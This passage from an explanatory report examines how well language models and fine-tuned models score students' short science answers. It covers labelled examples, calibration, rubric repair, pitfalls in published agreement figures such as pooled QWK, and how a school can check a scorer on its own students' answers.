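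The language models judged one criterion at a time. Each prompt contained between two and ten labelled examples, half of them meeting the criterion and half not, and the majority of three runs decided. The team also fine-tuned a BERT-type model on 669 students' answers to each question. All scorers then marked the answers of another 152 students, and the team compared them with the scores of a biology education expert. The measure is the number of criteria on which a scorer differed from the expert:

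d = |h₁ − m₁| + |h₂ − m₂| + … + |h₁₀ − m₁₀|

Here h is the expert's decision on a criterion (1 or 0) and m is the other scorer's. The "all answers" columns below show the mean of d over totals from 0 to 10, with each total weighted equally. The "half-right" columns show the same for answers that met four to seven criteria.

| Scorer | Smoking, all answers | Smoking, half-right | Anaemia, all answers | Anaemia, half-right |
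|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| BERT-type model, fine-tuned on 669 answers | 0.79 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ten examples | 0.91 | 1.4 | 3.86 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples | 1.40 | 2.3 | 1.38 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2, ten examples | 1.66 | 2.6 | 1.42 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 1.89 | 3.1 | 2.01 | 3.1 |

More examples helped GPT-4o, but most of the gain came early. On the smoking question, its average fell from 1.89 to 1.50 between two and four examples, then hardly changed until the tenth. Each of the ten criteria had its own set of examples, so using ten per criterion could mean labelling up to 100 different answers for one question.

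Errors were concentrated on half-right answers. This is not just because half-right answers can receive both false passes and false fails, while answers at either end of the scale can receive only one kind. If the chance of each kind of error were the same for all answers, the average number of errors would follow a straight line from one end of the scale to the other. On the smoking question, GPT-4o with ten examples got an average of 0.60 criteria wrong on answers that met none and 0.18 on answers that met all ten. A straight line would put answers that met five at about 0.4, but the actual figure was 2.40. The second human showed no such peak, so these answers were not hopelessly ambiguous.

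The fine-tuned model made roughly half as many errors as GPT-4o on half-right answers, but it did not have this advantage on the highest-scoring answers. On perfect answers to the anaemia question, GPT-4o made no errors, while the fine-tuned model got 1.18 criteria wrong on average.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the prompted models on one question and by far the worst on the other, even though the two questions shared a rubric. On anaemia answers that the expert judged to meet none of the ten criteria, it credited an average of 5.57, compared with 0.80 for such answers to the smoking question. The team had taken its prompts from earlier work with GPT-4o, which may explain both Claude's uneven results and the lack of improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Prompts written for the newer models might have done better.

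The human benchmark is also demanding. The two experts had worked together on the same rubric before, when their kappa on the separate criteria was between 0.89 and 0.98, and two teachers from different schools would probably agree less. The study reports no kappa for the models, and d does not show whether half-right students got too much credit or too little. Cost might rule out the method anyway. Each answer needed 30 model calls, and the team spent around $1,000 on GPT-5.2 and Claude, about $1.60 per answer for each model.

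### Calibration with a few dozen answers

Labelled answers can also be useful after the model has scored. Calibration maps the model's scores onto the human scale by finding the model score at which each human level begins. Suppose a model scores answers from 0 to 4 and passes those with 3.0 or more. A teacher labels ten answers. Four are wrong, with scores of 1.2, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6, and six are right, with scores of 2.4, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2, 3.6 and 3.8. The pass mark of 3.0 fails two right answers. Lowering it to 2.8 leaves one false fail, and lowering it to 2.4 leaves one false pass instead. Ten labels are enough to suggest that 3.0 is too strict, but not to choose between 2.4 and 2.8.

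The November 2026 essay study, *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, used a more elaborate version. It covers 1,000 American school essays with human scores from 1 to 6. The open-weight models gave 97% of their scores as 2, 3 or 4, whereas people gave 85%, so the models needed stretching at both ends. The researchers first computed a continuous score

s = β₀ + β₁m + β₂ℓ

where m is the average score from the three best models, ℓ is the logarithm of the essay's length in words, and the labelled essays determine the three β values. They then placed five cut-points on s to separate the six levels, choosing the positions that gave the highest QWK on the labelled essays. In one run the cut-points were 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. One essay of 610 words got a 3 from each of the three models, and its s came to about 3.7. It therefore passed three cut-points and received a 4. (The human score was 5.)

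The QWK on the remaining essays was 0.716 with 25 labelled essays, 0.758 with 100, and 0.771 with 400. The best model without calibration reached 0.575, and two human scorers agree at 0.745 on this dataset.

Much of the improvement in essay scoring came from essay length. When length was left out, the three models' average reached only 0.621 with 100 labelled essays. Length was nearly useless for separating right from wrong science answers in Zhao and Li's data, so a science teacher who labels 25 answers shouldn't expect a similar jump. The evidence on science answers is thin, and a lower pass mark barely helped the strictest model in that study.

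Calibration also needs a machine score with fine steps. A single model's whole-number scores leave few places to put a cut, and calibrating the best single essay model on 100 essays lowered its QWK to 0.538. A scorer that adds up points for separate criteria offers more possible cut-points, but moving them cannot change the order of the answers. If the machine gives a contradictory answer more points than a correct one, any pass mark low enough to pass the correct answer will also pass the contradictory one.

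Using a better model may improve scoring as much as adding labelled answers does. The essay researchers also scored 50 of the essays with newer commercial models, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 with no labelled essays. With only 50 essays, the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85, so this is only weak evidence.

### Learning curves from 100 to 1,600 answers

Before large language models, building a scorer normally took hundreds of labelled answers. Heilman and Madnani (2015), in *The Impact of Training Data on Automated Short Answer Scoring Performance*, measured how scoring performance changed as the number of labelled answers grew. They used 44 questions, of which seven were on middle-school science, ten were from ASAP-SAS, and the rest were on mathematics and reading. Their program learned from the words, word pairs and length of each answer. They trained it on random samples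 of increasing size, with 20 samples at each size.

| Labelled answers | Mean QWK | Lowest question | Highest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.343 | 0.782 |
| 200 | 0.649 | 0.418 | 0.810 |
| 400 | 0.688 | 0.473 | 0.828 |
| 800 | 0.730 | 0.540 | 0.851 |
| 1,600 | 0.747 | 0.590 | 0.863 |

Each doubling of the number of labelled answers raised agreement by between 0.02 and 0.05. (The lower rows cover fewer questions, because some had only a few hundred answers.) The differences between questions were larger than the gains from extra labels. Agreement was higher on some questions with 100 labelled answers than on others with 1,600. Heilman and Madnani tried to predict the agreement on a new question from the number of labelled answers, their length and the score levels. For the science questions the prediction was off by 0.14 on average, the worst result among their five datasets.

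These figures are out of date because current models start with much higher scores. With a rubric and no labelled answers, GPT-5-mini reached a QWK of 0.67 on the ALICE questions. The 2015 program needed 200 to 400 labelled answers to reach roughly the same score, although on different questions. Adding more labels probably still brings diminishing returns in fine-tuning.

### Which answers to label

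The choice of which answers to label matters most when only a few are labelled. Zesch, Heilman and Cahill (2015), in *Reducing Annotation Efforts in Supervised Short Answer Scoring*, drew 1,000 random training sets of each size from ASAP-SAS. Among the small sets, the worst produced scorers with a QWK near zero, while the best came close to the QWK from training on the full set.

To label answers that differed as much as possible from one another, Zesch and colleagues grouped the answers by wording and labelled the most central one in each group. On ASAP-SAS this did slightly worse than an average random draw, though it offered some protection against the worst draws. Similar wording is a poor guide to similar scores, since "the solution is A" and "the solution is not A" end up in the same group.

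Active learning takes a different approach and lets the half-trained program pick the next answer for a person to label. Horbach and Palmer (2016), in *Investigating Active Learning for Short-Answer Scoring*, compared several rules for picking. The successful ones chose answers on which the program was uncertain, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

where the sum runs over the possible scores and p is the program's probability for each. An answer with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11 and would teach the program little. One with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three scores, so a person should label it next.

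The best rule also favoured rare scores. Compared with random choice, it reduced the error (the distance between a weighted kappa and 1) by an average of 4.7% over the first 300 labels, on test sets of 460 to 779 answers per question. This small gain varied widely between questions. The reduction averaged about 11% on the five questions that Higgins and colleagues class as science or biology, and was 24% on question 6, but the five reading questions showed no gain on average. Most answers to questions 5 and 6 score zero, so a random sample is mostly wrong answers, while the uncertainty rule selects the rare good ones. Picking the most varied or the most typical answers was clearly worse than picking at random.

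In the same study, starting with one labelled answer for each score worked better than starting with 20 chosen at random, and a teacher could find those answers by skimming the pile. Updating the model after each new labelled answer also worked better than updating it after every 20.

Horbach and Palmer trained classifiers, so their results may not hold for examples in a prompt. In the biology study, the errors were in half-right answers, which suggests using those as prompt examples. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest including more of them but did not test this. Whichever rule a teacher uses to choose examples, calibration and any estimate of accuracy need a random sample, because a set of deliberately difficult answers does not represent the class.

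### Repairing the rubric or the prompt

When the machine scores a labelled answer wrongly, the teacher may be able to see why and change the instructions. Cohn, Hutchins and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses*, developed a procedure for this with GPT-4. The answers came from middle-school students, who explained what was right or wrong with a fictional student's diagram of rainwater, in which arrows stood for rain, absorption and runoff.

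1. Two people independently score a fifth of the answers, discuss every disagreement and write down what caused it.
2. They put the question, the rubric and a few scored answers into the prompt, including some on which they had disagreed. Each example comes with an explanation that quotes the student, cites the rubric and states the score.
3. They run the prompt on further labelled answers and look for a common cause behind the errors. Then they add answers that show the problem, with the correct reasoning.

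In one case, GPT-4 gave a point to students who wrote that "the arrows" should change direction, although only the runoff arrow pointed the wrong way. This error accounted for more than half of the false passes on that point. The table shows QWK at each stage, measured on at most 54 test answers per question.

| Question | Rubric only | With 4–5 scored examples | With explanations added | With 9–12 examples, some chosen from errors |
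|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one point) | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 2 (four points) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 3 (four points) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The full procedure beat the rubric alone on every question, but not every step helped. Plain examples made scoring worse on question 2, as did explanations on questions 1 and 3. With so few test answers, one or two changed scores can produce swings like these. The last step, the repair, also lowered QWK from 0.84 to 0.75 on the point about the runoff arrow.

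The team could not fix the scoring of Question 2 by changing the prompt. The question asked what the diagram did well, and some students mentioned the absorption arrow, which was too large. The human scorers gave no point for this, but GPT-4 did. When the team corrected GPT-4, it began to make mistakes on answers it had previously scored correctly. The team concluded that both the question and the rubric needed rewriting.

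Developing the prompts involved many more labelled answers than the 9 to 12 examples in the finished versions. For every example in the initial prompt, the team had about 43 other labelled answers to look for errors in, or roughly 200 per question.

Cohn, T S and colleagues (2025), in *CoTAL*, revised the procedure because too many examples had made GPT-4 follow them too closely. They now added only one example to correct the most persistent error, and wrote the human scorers' agreements into the prompt as general guidelines. One guideline told the model to ignore the order in which students listed three rules. The comparison was with GPT-4 without examples, on 32 or 33 test answers per task:

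- On a task about the rules linking rainfall, absorption and runoff, QWK for the total score rose from 0.930 to 0.968.
- On a task about finding errors in a computer model of runoff, it rose from 0.561 to 0.779.
- On a task about fair tests of two designs, it slipped from 0.970 to 0.965, although the number of wrong scores fell from four to two.

The large gain on the second task came from guidelines and explained examples alone, because the prompt had already reached GPT-4's length limit and the error-driven step could not be added. On the first task, GPT-4 without examples added up its own points incorrectly for 7 of the 32 answers, so it is safer to total the points in a spreadsheet.

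Software can now repair the rubric as well. The program in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of human scores against machine scores, like the one used earlier to explain kappa, to find the most frequent kinds of error, such as a 1 in place of a 2. For each kind, a language model receives some of the misjudged answers, diagnoses the error and proposes a new rule. The program keeps the versions of the rubric that do best on other labelled answers and repeats the process up to six times. This costs about $2 per question.

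One of their questions asked elementary-school students how a falcon sees a pigeon. The rubric gives a 2 for one or two correct steps in the path of the light and a 1 for none, but GPT-4o-mini kept giving a 1 to answers that deserved a 2. Repair raised its kappa on this question from 0.04 to 0.56. Average kappa rose from 0.14 to 0.59 over five elementary science questions, and from 0.25 to 0.55 over 11 yes-or-no criteria for a high-school physics question. Repair needed roughly 160 to 350 labelled answers per question, and the test sets had only about 40 to 90 answers. It did not fix the scoring on every criterion. On one physics criterion, accuracy rose from 0.15 to 0.90 but kappa remained around zero, because almost all the answers had the same label.

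This kind of repair, unlike fine-tuning, produces a text that a teacher can read. That matters because the teacher might reject a rule even if it improves agreement on past answers.

### What each amount of labelling has bought

Figures are comparable within a row of this table but not between rows, because the questions and statistics differ.

| Labelled answers per question | What they bought | What they did not buy | Source |
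|---|---|---|---|
| A few, in the prompt | GPT-4's kappa rose from 0.68 to 0.70 | Agreement as high as between teachers (0.75) | Henkel and colleagues |
| 9–12, in the prompt | GPT-4's QWK was 0.30, against 0.26 without examples | A usable scorer for longer answers | Chamieh and colleagues |
| Up to 100, ten per criterion | GPT-4o got about 1.4 of ten criteria wrong, against 1.9–2.0 with two per criterion | Reliable scores for half-right answers (more than two criteria wrong) | Gurin Schleifer and colleagues |
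| 25–100, for calibration | QWK of 0.716–0.758 on essays, against 0.575 without calibration | Evidence of a similar gain on science answers | *Close in Order, Off in Scale* |
| About 200, for repairing a prompt | GPT-4's QWK rose from 0.65–0.85 to 0.87–0.95 | A cure for an unclear question | Cohn and colleagues, 2024 |
| About 160–350, for automatic rubric repair | GPT-4o-mini's average kappa rose from 0.14 to 0.59 and from 0.25 to 0.55 | Agreement on criteria where nearly all answers have the same label | Chu and colleagues |
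| 669, for fine-tuning | 0.8–0.9 of ten criteria wrong | The accuracy of a second expert (0.2–0.3 wrong) | Gurin Schleifer and colleagues |
| 1,600, for a 2015 program | Mean QWK of 0.747, against 0.600 with 100 answers | Similar results on every question (0.59–0.86) | Heilman and Madnani |

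## Why published figures do not carry over to a new question

A model's published QWK of 0.83 on science answers is not a reliable guide to how well it will score a teacher's own question, even if the figure is correct. Agreement with human scores depends on the question, the prompt and the mix of answers as well as on the model. The way researchers select and combine their results can also raise the published figure.

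### What varies across 890 results

The most systematic attempt to separate these influences is Hardy's meta-analysis of the ten ASAP-SAS questions. Its 890 results come from eight studies dated 2019 to 2026. Each result is the QWK of one model, set up in one way, on one question. QWK behaves awkwardly in a regression because its uncertainty shrinks as it approaches 1, so Hardy first converts it:

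z = ½ ln[(1 + QWK) / (1 − QWK)]

The regression then predicts z from a few properties, including whether the question is about reading or science, how well two people agreed when scoring it, how large the model is, and whether the model is GPT-style (it generates text piece by piece) or an encoder such as BERT (it takes in the whole answer at once). It also adjusts for the particular study, model and training method, because results that share one of these tend to be similar. The fullest version also adjusts separately for each of the ten questions, since a model may do well on one question and badly on another.

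In that version, the named properties account for about 24% of the variation in z, and the share rises to about 88% with the adjustments. Most of the variation is therefore specific to particular combinations of a question with a study, a model or a training method. For several questions, the differences between studies and between training methods were larger than those between models. Knowing which model a product uses is not enough to predict how well it will score answers to a given question.

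Agreement was lower on reading than on science in every version of the regression. At face value, the estimate implies that a QWK of 0.75 on a science question would drop to about 0.64 on a reading question. An average over all ten questions therefore probably understates agreement on science.

The result for GPT-style models is less certain. Hardy reports in the abstract that they trail encoders "by 0.37". This figure appears to be the regression coefficient, −0.39, converted back with the inverse of the formula above, and is easy to misread as a difference in QWK. For an encoder with a QWK of 0.75, the coefficient implies a QWK of about 0.52 for a GPT-style model, a gap of 0.23. Hardy also warns readers to trust only the direction of the coefficients, not their size.

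Even the direction is doubtful here. The 95% interval for the GPT-style penalty includes zero in four of the seven main versions of the regression. It also includes zero in eight of the nine versions that Hardy fitted after removing two studies with suspected errors, one of which supplies 360 of the 890 results. (On one question, that study's agreement was so close to chance that Hardy thinks its researchers had paired the answers with the wrong scores.)

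The comparison is also uneven because all 320 results from BERT-type and similar models came from fine-tuning, while only 80 of the 570 results from GPT-style models did. The regression adjusts for training method, but it includes no results from BERT-type or similar models used without labelled answers to compare with those from prompted models.

The models are also old; the newest, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, are from 2024 and 2025. In the more recent ALICE tests, Sun and colleagues' best fine-tuned scorers were based on Llama, a GPT-style model, and beat the BERT-type ones. So the difference between the two designs may matter less than Hardy suggests.

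Hardy's finding that human agreement doesn't predict the models' agreement rests on an estimate of zero with an interval from −0.27 to 0.28. With only ten questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate link, but question 7 shows that models can agree much less than people do. It asks for one trait of a character called Rose and a detail from the story that supports it. Two people agreed at a QWK of 0.97, while the best model reached 0.73 and GPT-4 reached 0.50. Students often wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping", which describes a passing mood or action rather than a trait. People easily saw the difference, but models often missed it, and more detailed instructions and the full story hardly helped in Hardy's informal trials. Models could have the same trouble with a science question that asks for an explanation and mostly gets descriptions.

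### Questions that go missing

Hardy found 75 studies that tested BERT- or GPT-type models on ASAP-SAS. Of these, 65 did not report QWK, the dataset's standard measure, or did not cover all ten questions. None of the studies that reported only some of the questions chose the ones with lower agreement. Hardy concludes that researchers are hiding bad results.

Some of these omissions surely have innocent explanations. A science education researcher has good reason to drop the five reading questions, and a computer scientist may report accuracy or F1 because earlier papers did. But if difficult questions tend to be dropped before publication, for whatever reason, the published figures are too optimistic for a new question that has not gone through the same selection.

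Researchers can also choose which models' and prompts' results to report. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that some reported only their best agreement, while others gave an average or a range. In one study that gave a range, QWK ran from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and dataset. A reader shown only the 0.59 would not know how much the results varied.

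### A high figure from Massachusetts

Tian and colleagues report much better agreement for models from 2025. They collected 262 science answers to 64 questions from the 2021 to 2025 Massachusetts state tests for grade 5, grade 8 and high school.

| Model | Answers scored, of 262 | Exact agreement | Within one point | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 58.2% | 96.2% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 173 | 54.9% | 92.5% | not calculated |
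| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 54.4% | 95.6% | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 255 | 58.4% | 95.7% | 0.83 |

A QWK above 0.80 is usually considered strong, yet more than 40% of the scores differed from the official ones. Tian and colleagues cite exact-agreement targets of 85% on two-point scales and 60% on six-point scales. No model reached even 60%. The models also tended to score too generously and had difficulty giving zeros, although the prompt discouraged lenient grading.

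GPT-5 returned no usable score for 104 of the 262 answers. Tian and colleagues list timeouts and badly formatted replies as typical causes, and they acknowledge that models may fail more often on long or confusing answers. If that happened here, the figures are based on the easier part of the test.

The choice of answers matters even more. Massachusetts publishes specimen answers to its released questions, and the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *2025 Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System MCAS Sample Student Work and Scoring Guides* (2025) includes, with few exceptions, at least two at the highest score. The department describes the specimens for the 2022 tests as "selections of actual student work", so they are real answers but not a random sample.

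Tian and colleagues don't say how they chose their test answers, but they seem to have used these specimens. They had about four answers per science question. In mathematics, where most questions are scored from 0 to 4, they had 332 answers to 68 questions, or roughly one for each of the five scores. A random sample of students' work would probably include more answers to each question.

If the test answers were specimens, they were probably clearer than a class's answers, with fewer borderline cases. They may also have been in the models' training data, since the state had put them on the web. The prompt contained sample answers for different scores, and Tian and colleagues don't say whether they kept these separate from the answers being scored. With only about four per question, any overlap would inflate agreement considerably.

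Five of the nine authors list an affiliation with Colleague AI, a company that sells AI tools to schools. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the authors recommend the scores for formative use only. But repeating the test on a random sample of answers, with researchers who have no commercial interest in the results, would provide much stronger evidence.

### How pooling raises QWK

Exact agreement of 58% can go with a QWK of 0.83 partly because QWK penalises one-point errors only lightly. Another reason is that Tian and colleagues calculated a single QWK over 64 questions with various score ranges.

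The chance disagreement in the QWK formula is the disagreement that would result if each scorer's marks were shuffled among the answers. When researchers pool several questions, the shuffling also moves marks between questions, so a 4 from a long question may land on an answer that could earn at most one point. This makes the chance disagreement very large, so the actual disagreement looks small in comparison, although the scoring is no better.

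In an extreme invented example, a teacher scores 100 answers to each of two questions. Question A is scored from 0 to 1, and half the answers get a 0 and half a 1. Question B is scored from 0 to 4, but it is easy, and half the answers get a 3 and half a 4. The machine's scores don't depend on the content of the answers. Each is set by a coin toss, between 0 and 1 on question A and between 3 and 4 on question B, and the tosses happen to split evenly.

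| | Question A | Question B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Within one point | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average squared disagreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared disagreement expected by chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| QWK | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

QWK for the pooled answers is 1 − 0.5/5.0 = 0.90, even though the machine's scores show only which question an answer belongs to and contain no information about whether it is right.

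The Massachusetts models certainly did better than a coin. How much of their 0.83 comes from pooling is impossible to tell without the separate results, and four answers per question are too few to calculate a meaningful QWK for any one of them. The published error size does show how much the scale matters. GPT-5's average squared disagreement on science was 0.76², or about 0.58. If both scorers spread their marks evenly over the scale, errors of that size would give these values:

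| Scale | Expected squared disagreement | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| 0–3 | 2.50 | 0.77 |
| 0–4 | 4.00 | 0.86 |

These figures show that 0.83 is a poor guide to a question worth two points. They are not estimates of GPT-5's agreement on such questions, because errors would probably be smaller on a shorter scale.

Pooling may also explain some unusually high results on essays. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 14 collections of essays and short answers. The models' average QWK over all the essay collections was only about 0.43, but GPT-4o-mini reached 0.96 on one of them. That collection combines eight tasks with scales from 0–3 up to 0–60, and the prompts state the permitted range. If the 0.96 was calculated over all eight tasks together, a model could achieve much of that agreement just by keeping each score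 within the stated range.

Pooling questions that share a scale can cause a milder version of the problem if some are much easier than others, so GPT-5-mini's pooled QWK of 0.67 on ALICE may be slightly inflated.

### The mix of scores

A set of specimens with one answer per score also differs from a class in its distribution of scores, which affects QWK even when the errors are the same size. If the mean squared disagreement between human and machine scores is 0.58 on a scale of 0–3, QWK is 0.77 when scores are spread evenly. In a class where 10% score 0, 70% score 1, 15% score 2 and 5% score 3, the same disagreement gives a QWK of 0.32, assuming the machine gives each score as often as the human marker does. QWK is lower because the students' scores vary less.

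Because of this sensitivity, some researchers report how often two scores fall within one point of each other. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) does so because QWK can be misleadingly high or low when scores are very skewed. But the within-one-point rate is even easier to misread on short scales. Two scorers who mark at random from 0 to 2, using each score equally often, will be within one point of each other 78% of the time. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) notes that such match rates do not correct for chance and do not establish agreement. The Massachusetts figures of 92% to 96% within one point are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than they appear.

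### Prompts and rubrics

Two studies in Hardy's collection prompted models, without fine-tuning, to score answers to the same ten questions. One used GPT-4 and had a median QWK of 0.63. The other used six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and had a median of 0.45. The second study is the one with the suspected labelling error, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

Seuti and Ray Choudhury's results isolate the prompt better because the model and the answers stay the same. On short engineering answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a QWK of −0.20 with five scored examples in the prompt and 0.26 with general scoring principles instead. Its agreement was worse than chance with the examples. On chemistry answers the order reversed, with 0.70 for the examples and 0.51 for the principles. Someone who had found the better prompt for chemistry would have chosen the worse one for engineering. (The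 prompt templates have no place for a question's own rubric, so a more complete prompt might well have done better on both.)

The rubrics in published tests have usually been prepared with more care than a teacher can give to one written the evening before a lesson. Subject experts wrote the ALICE rubrics, and Sun and colleagues used comments from pilot rounds to refine the wording before the main scoring. Massachusetts trains its scorers on each question's rubric and has them discuss borderline cases.

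Adding detail to a rubric does not always help. Tian and colleagues cite a study of essay scoring in which three of four models were just as accurate with a simplified rubric, and one did worse with the detailed version.

### Tests on unfamiliar questions

The most direct evidence on whether a scorer works on new questions comes from testing it on questions its developers left out of training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers to 90 ALICE questions, then tested it on new answers to those questions and on answers to 22 questions they had left out. Macro-F1 for the overall score fell from 0.77 on the familiar questions to 0.70 on the new ones. It fell from 0.71 to 0.58 for the use of scientific concepts and from 0.72 to 0.65 for skills such as reasoning.

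The rubric text helped the model score answers to new questions. In another set-up, the same model scored the use of concepts from only the concept's name, the student's answer and a sample solution, and its macro-F1 on new questions was 0.41. Adding the question and the rubric raised this to 0.53.

Even this test is easier than scoring a teacher's own questions, because the held-back questions came from the same project as the training questions and used the same style of rubric. They also included only three biology questions and two physics questions, compared with 12 in chemistry. A physics teacher can't conclude much from two questions, however many students answered them. As described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 did well on one biology question and badly on another with the same rubric, so a conclusion based on so few questions could be very wrong.

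Seuti and Ray Choudhury took the five scored examples in the prompt from a different dataset than the responses being scored. With examples from ASAP-SAS, QWK on short English writing tasks by Chinese students fell by 9% to 17%, depending on the model. When the models scored short answers using essays as examples, QWK fell by 13% to 76%. When they scored one essay collection using examples from another, QWK fell by 96% for Llama 4 Scout but rose by 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A teacher who reuses last term's examples for a new question could therefore get much less reliable scores, and can't judge the risk for one model from another model's results.

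### What to look for in a published figure

- **Results for each question.** The lowest figure is often more useful than the average. If there is only one QWK for many questions, check whether they share a scale.
- **Exact agreement and the full table of scores.** These show how many students got a wrong score and in which direction, which a high QWK can hide.
- **The source of the answers.** All the answers from several ordinary classes are better evidence than specimens or a set balanced by score.
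- **Answers without a score.** If the machine failed on more than a few, the agreement figure may cover only the easy ones.
- **The contents of the prompt.** A result that depends on an expert rubric or on labelled examples doesn't apply to a teacher who has neither.
- **Omitted questions, models or prompts.** Compare the number of questions in the results with the number in the dataset, and check whether the authors sell the product they tested.

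## Checking a scorer on local answers before use

A school has to test the scorer on its own students' answers because published figures are a poor guide to how well it will score a new question. At the marking speed Henkel and colleagues estimated, two people would each need about 40 minutes to mark the same 100 answers.

### The procedure

1. Settle the question, the rubric, the prompt and the model version. Write down what result would be good enough for the intended use, because anyone who sets the standard afterwards will be tempted to accept whatever came out.
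2. Draw answers at random from the students whose work the machine will score. The first 30 answers handed in are not a random sample, since quick finishers may write differently from everyone else. Leave in the blank, misspelt and off-topic answers.
3. Have two people score the sample with the rubric, without seeing the machine's scores or each other's. Keep both sets of original scores, even if the two people later agree on a final one.
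4. Keep these answers out of the prompt, and don't use them to improve the prompt or the rubric.
5. Run the scorer exactly as it will run in class. Count every answer without a usable score as a failure.
6. Set out the full table of human and machine scores and read it before calculating a summary statistic.

Step 4 is the easiest to get wrong. A teacher who finds five errors, rewords the prompt and retests it on the same answers will usually get better results, though partly because the prompt now fits those answers. With 100 labelled answers, the teacher could use 30 to adjust the prompt and hold back 70 for the check. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, argue that a scoring prompt needs to be specified and pilot-tested as carefully as a rubric, because small changes in wording can alter a model's output.

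A teacher with no colleague to help can score the sample twice, a couple of weeks apart. This measures the teacher's own consistency but not whether someone else would read the rubric the same way. Running the automated scorer several times cannot replace human scores, since GPT's scores in Zhao and Li's study were highly consistent but often wrong.

### How little a small sample proves

The invented table of 100 answers gave a kappa of 0.49. Another 100 answers from the same students would give a somewhat different figure. The approximate standard error of kappa is

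SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) / (1 − e)

where p and e are the observed and chance agreement and n is the number of answers. Here it is √(0.66 × 0.34/100) / 0.664, or 0.071. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is 0.14. The next table shows the intervals for the same rates of agreement in samples of different sizes.

| Answers | Kappa | 95% interval for kappa | 95% interval for exact agreement |
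|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.49 ± 0.26 | 0.23 to 0.74 | 49% to 83% |
| 100 | 0.49 ± 0.14 | 0.35 to 0.63 | 57% to 75% |
| 400 | 0.49 ± 0.07 | 0.42 to 0.56 | 61% to 71% |

A check on 30 answers can't distinguish a machine that scores poorly from one that agrees with the teacher about as well as a colleague would. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many answers. According to *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a medical review, estimating a kappa of 0.70 to within 0.05 takes 784 observations when the two categories are equally common. Small local checks are common in medicine too. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* used the formula above to plan a test of a commercial program on 59 cases, with an expected margin of 0.17 to 0.19 either way.

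The formula is rough for small samples and doesn't apply to QWK. The bootstrap can give an interval for QWK. A short program draws a new sample of the same size from the scored answers, allowing repeats, and recalculates QWK. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

### What a class of 30 can show

A small check is much better at exposing a bad scorer than at confirming a good one. If a scorer gets 10 of 30 answers wrong, the teacher can safely rule out that it is right 90% of the time, because a scorer that accurate would do that badly in fewer than one check in a thousand. If it gets three wrong, its long-run agreement could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. Even if it never confuses a 0 with a 2 in 30 answers, it could still do so in nearly one answer in ten.

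Reading the wrongly scored answers is also worthwhile. Finding three errors with a common cause, such as credit for any answer that mentions "particles", is more useful to a teacher than knowing the kappa. The errors may also show that the rubric is unclear.

Other classes that answer the same question can supply more answers for the check. Pooling their answers is sound if the classes use the same rubric and the students have had similar teaching. The teacher can also run the current model on answers from earlier years, whose human scores remain valid as long as the rubric hasn't changed.

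Pooled answers from only a few classes are weaker evidence than the same number of independent answers. The formula treats each answer as independent, but students often repeat a phrase their teacher used, and a scorer that misreads the phrase will make the same error many times. Ten answers from each of ten classes are better evidence than 50 from each of two. The data may also not show whether classes are similar enough to pool. Chance could easily produce agreement on 24 of 30 answers in one class and 18 of 30 in another, even if the scorer were equally accurate in both.

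Each question needs its own table. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) similarly recommend testing a model in each setting where it will be used and reporting how many it passes. Because this is impractical for hundreds of settings, they suggest testing a representative selection in that case. A school with a large question bank would then check a sample of questions and accept that the scorer may do worse on some of the others.

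### What to compare

Two human scorers, A and B, allow three comparisons: A with B, the machine with A, and the machine with B. All three should use the same answers and the same statistic. If A and B agree at a kappa of 0.60 and the machine agrees with them at 0.49 and 0.52, the machine's kappa with each person is about 0.1 lower than the kappa between the two people. With 100 answers, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

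Careless human scoring distorts this comparison. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, simulated 10,000 answers with known true scores and compared one fixed set of machine scores with human scorers of varying reliability. The machine's correlation with the average of two people was 0.86 when the people agreed closely and 0.69 when they agreed poorly. But its lead over human–human agreement, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, was larger when the people were unreliable. Exceeding human–human agreement is therefore weak evidence of a good machine scorer when the human scoring is careless.

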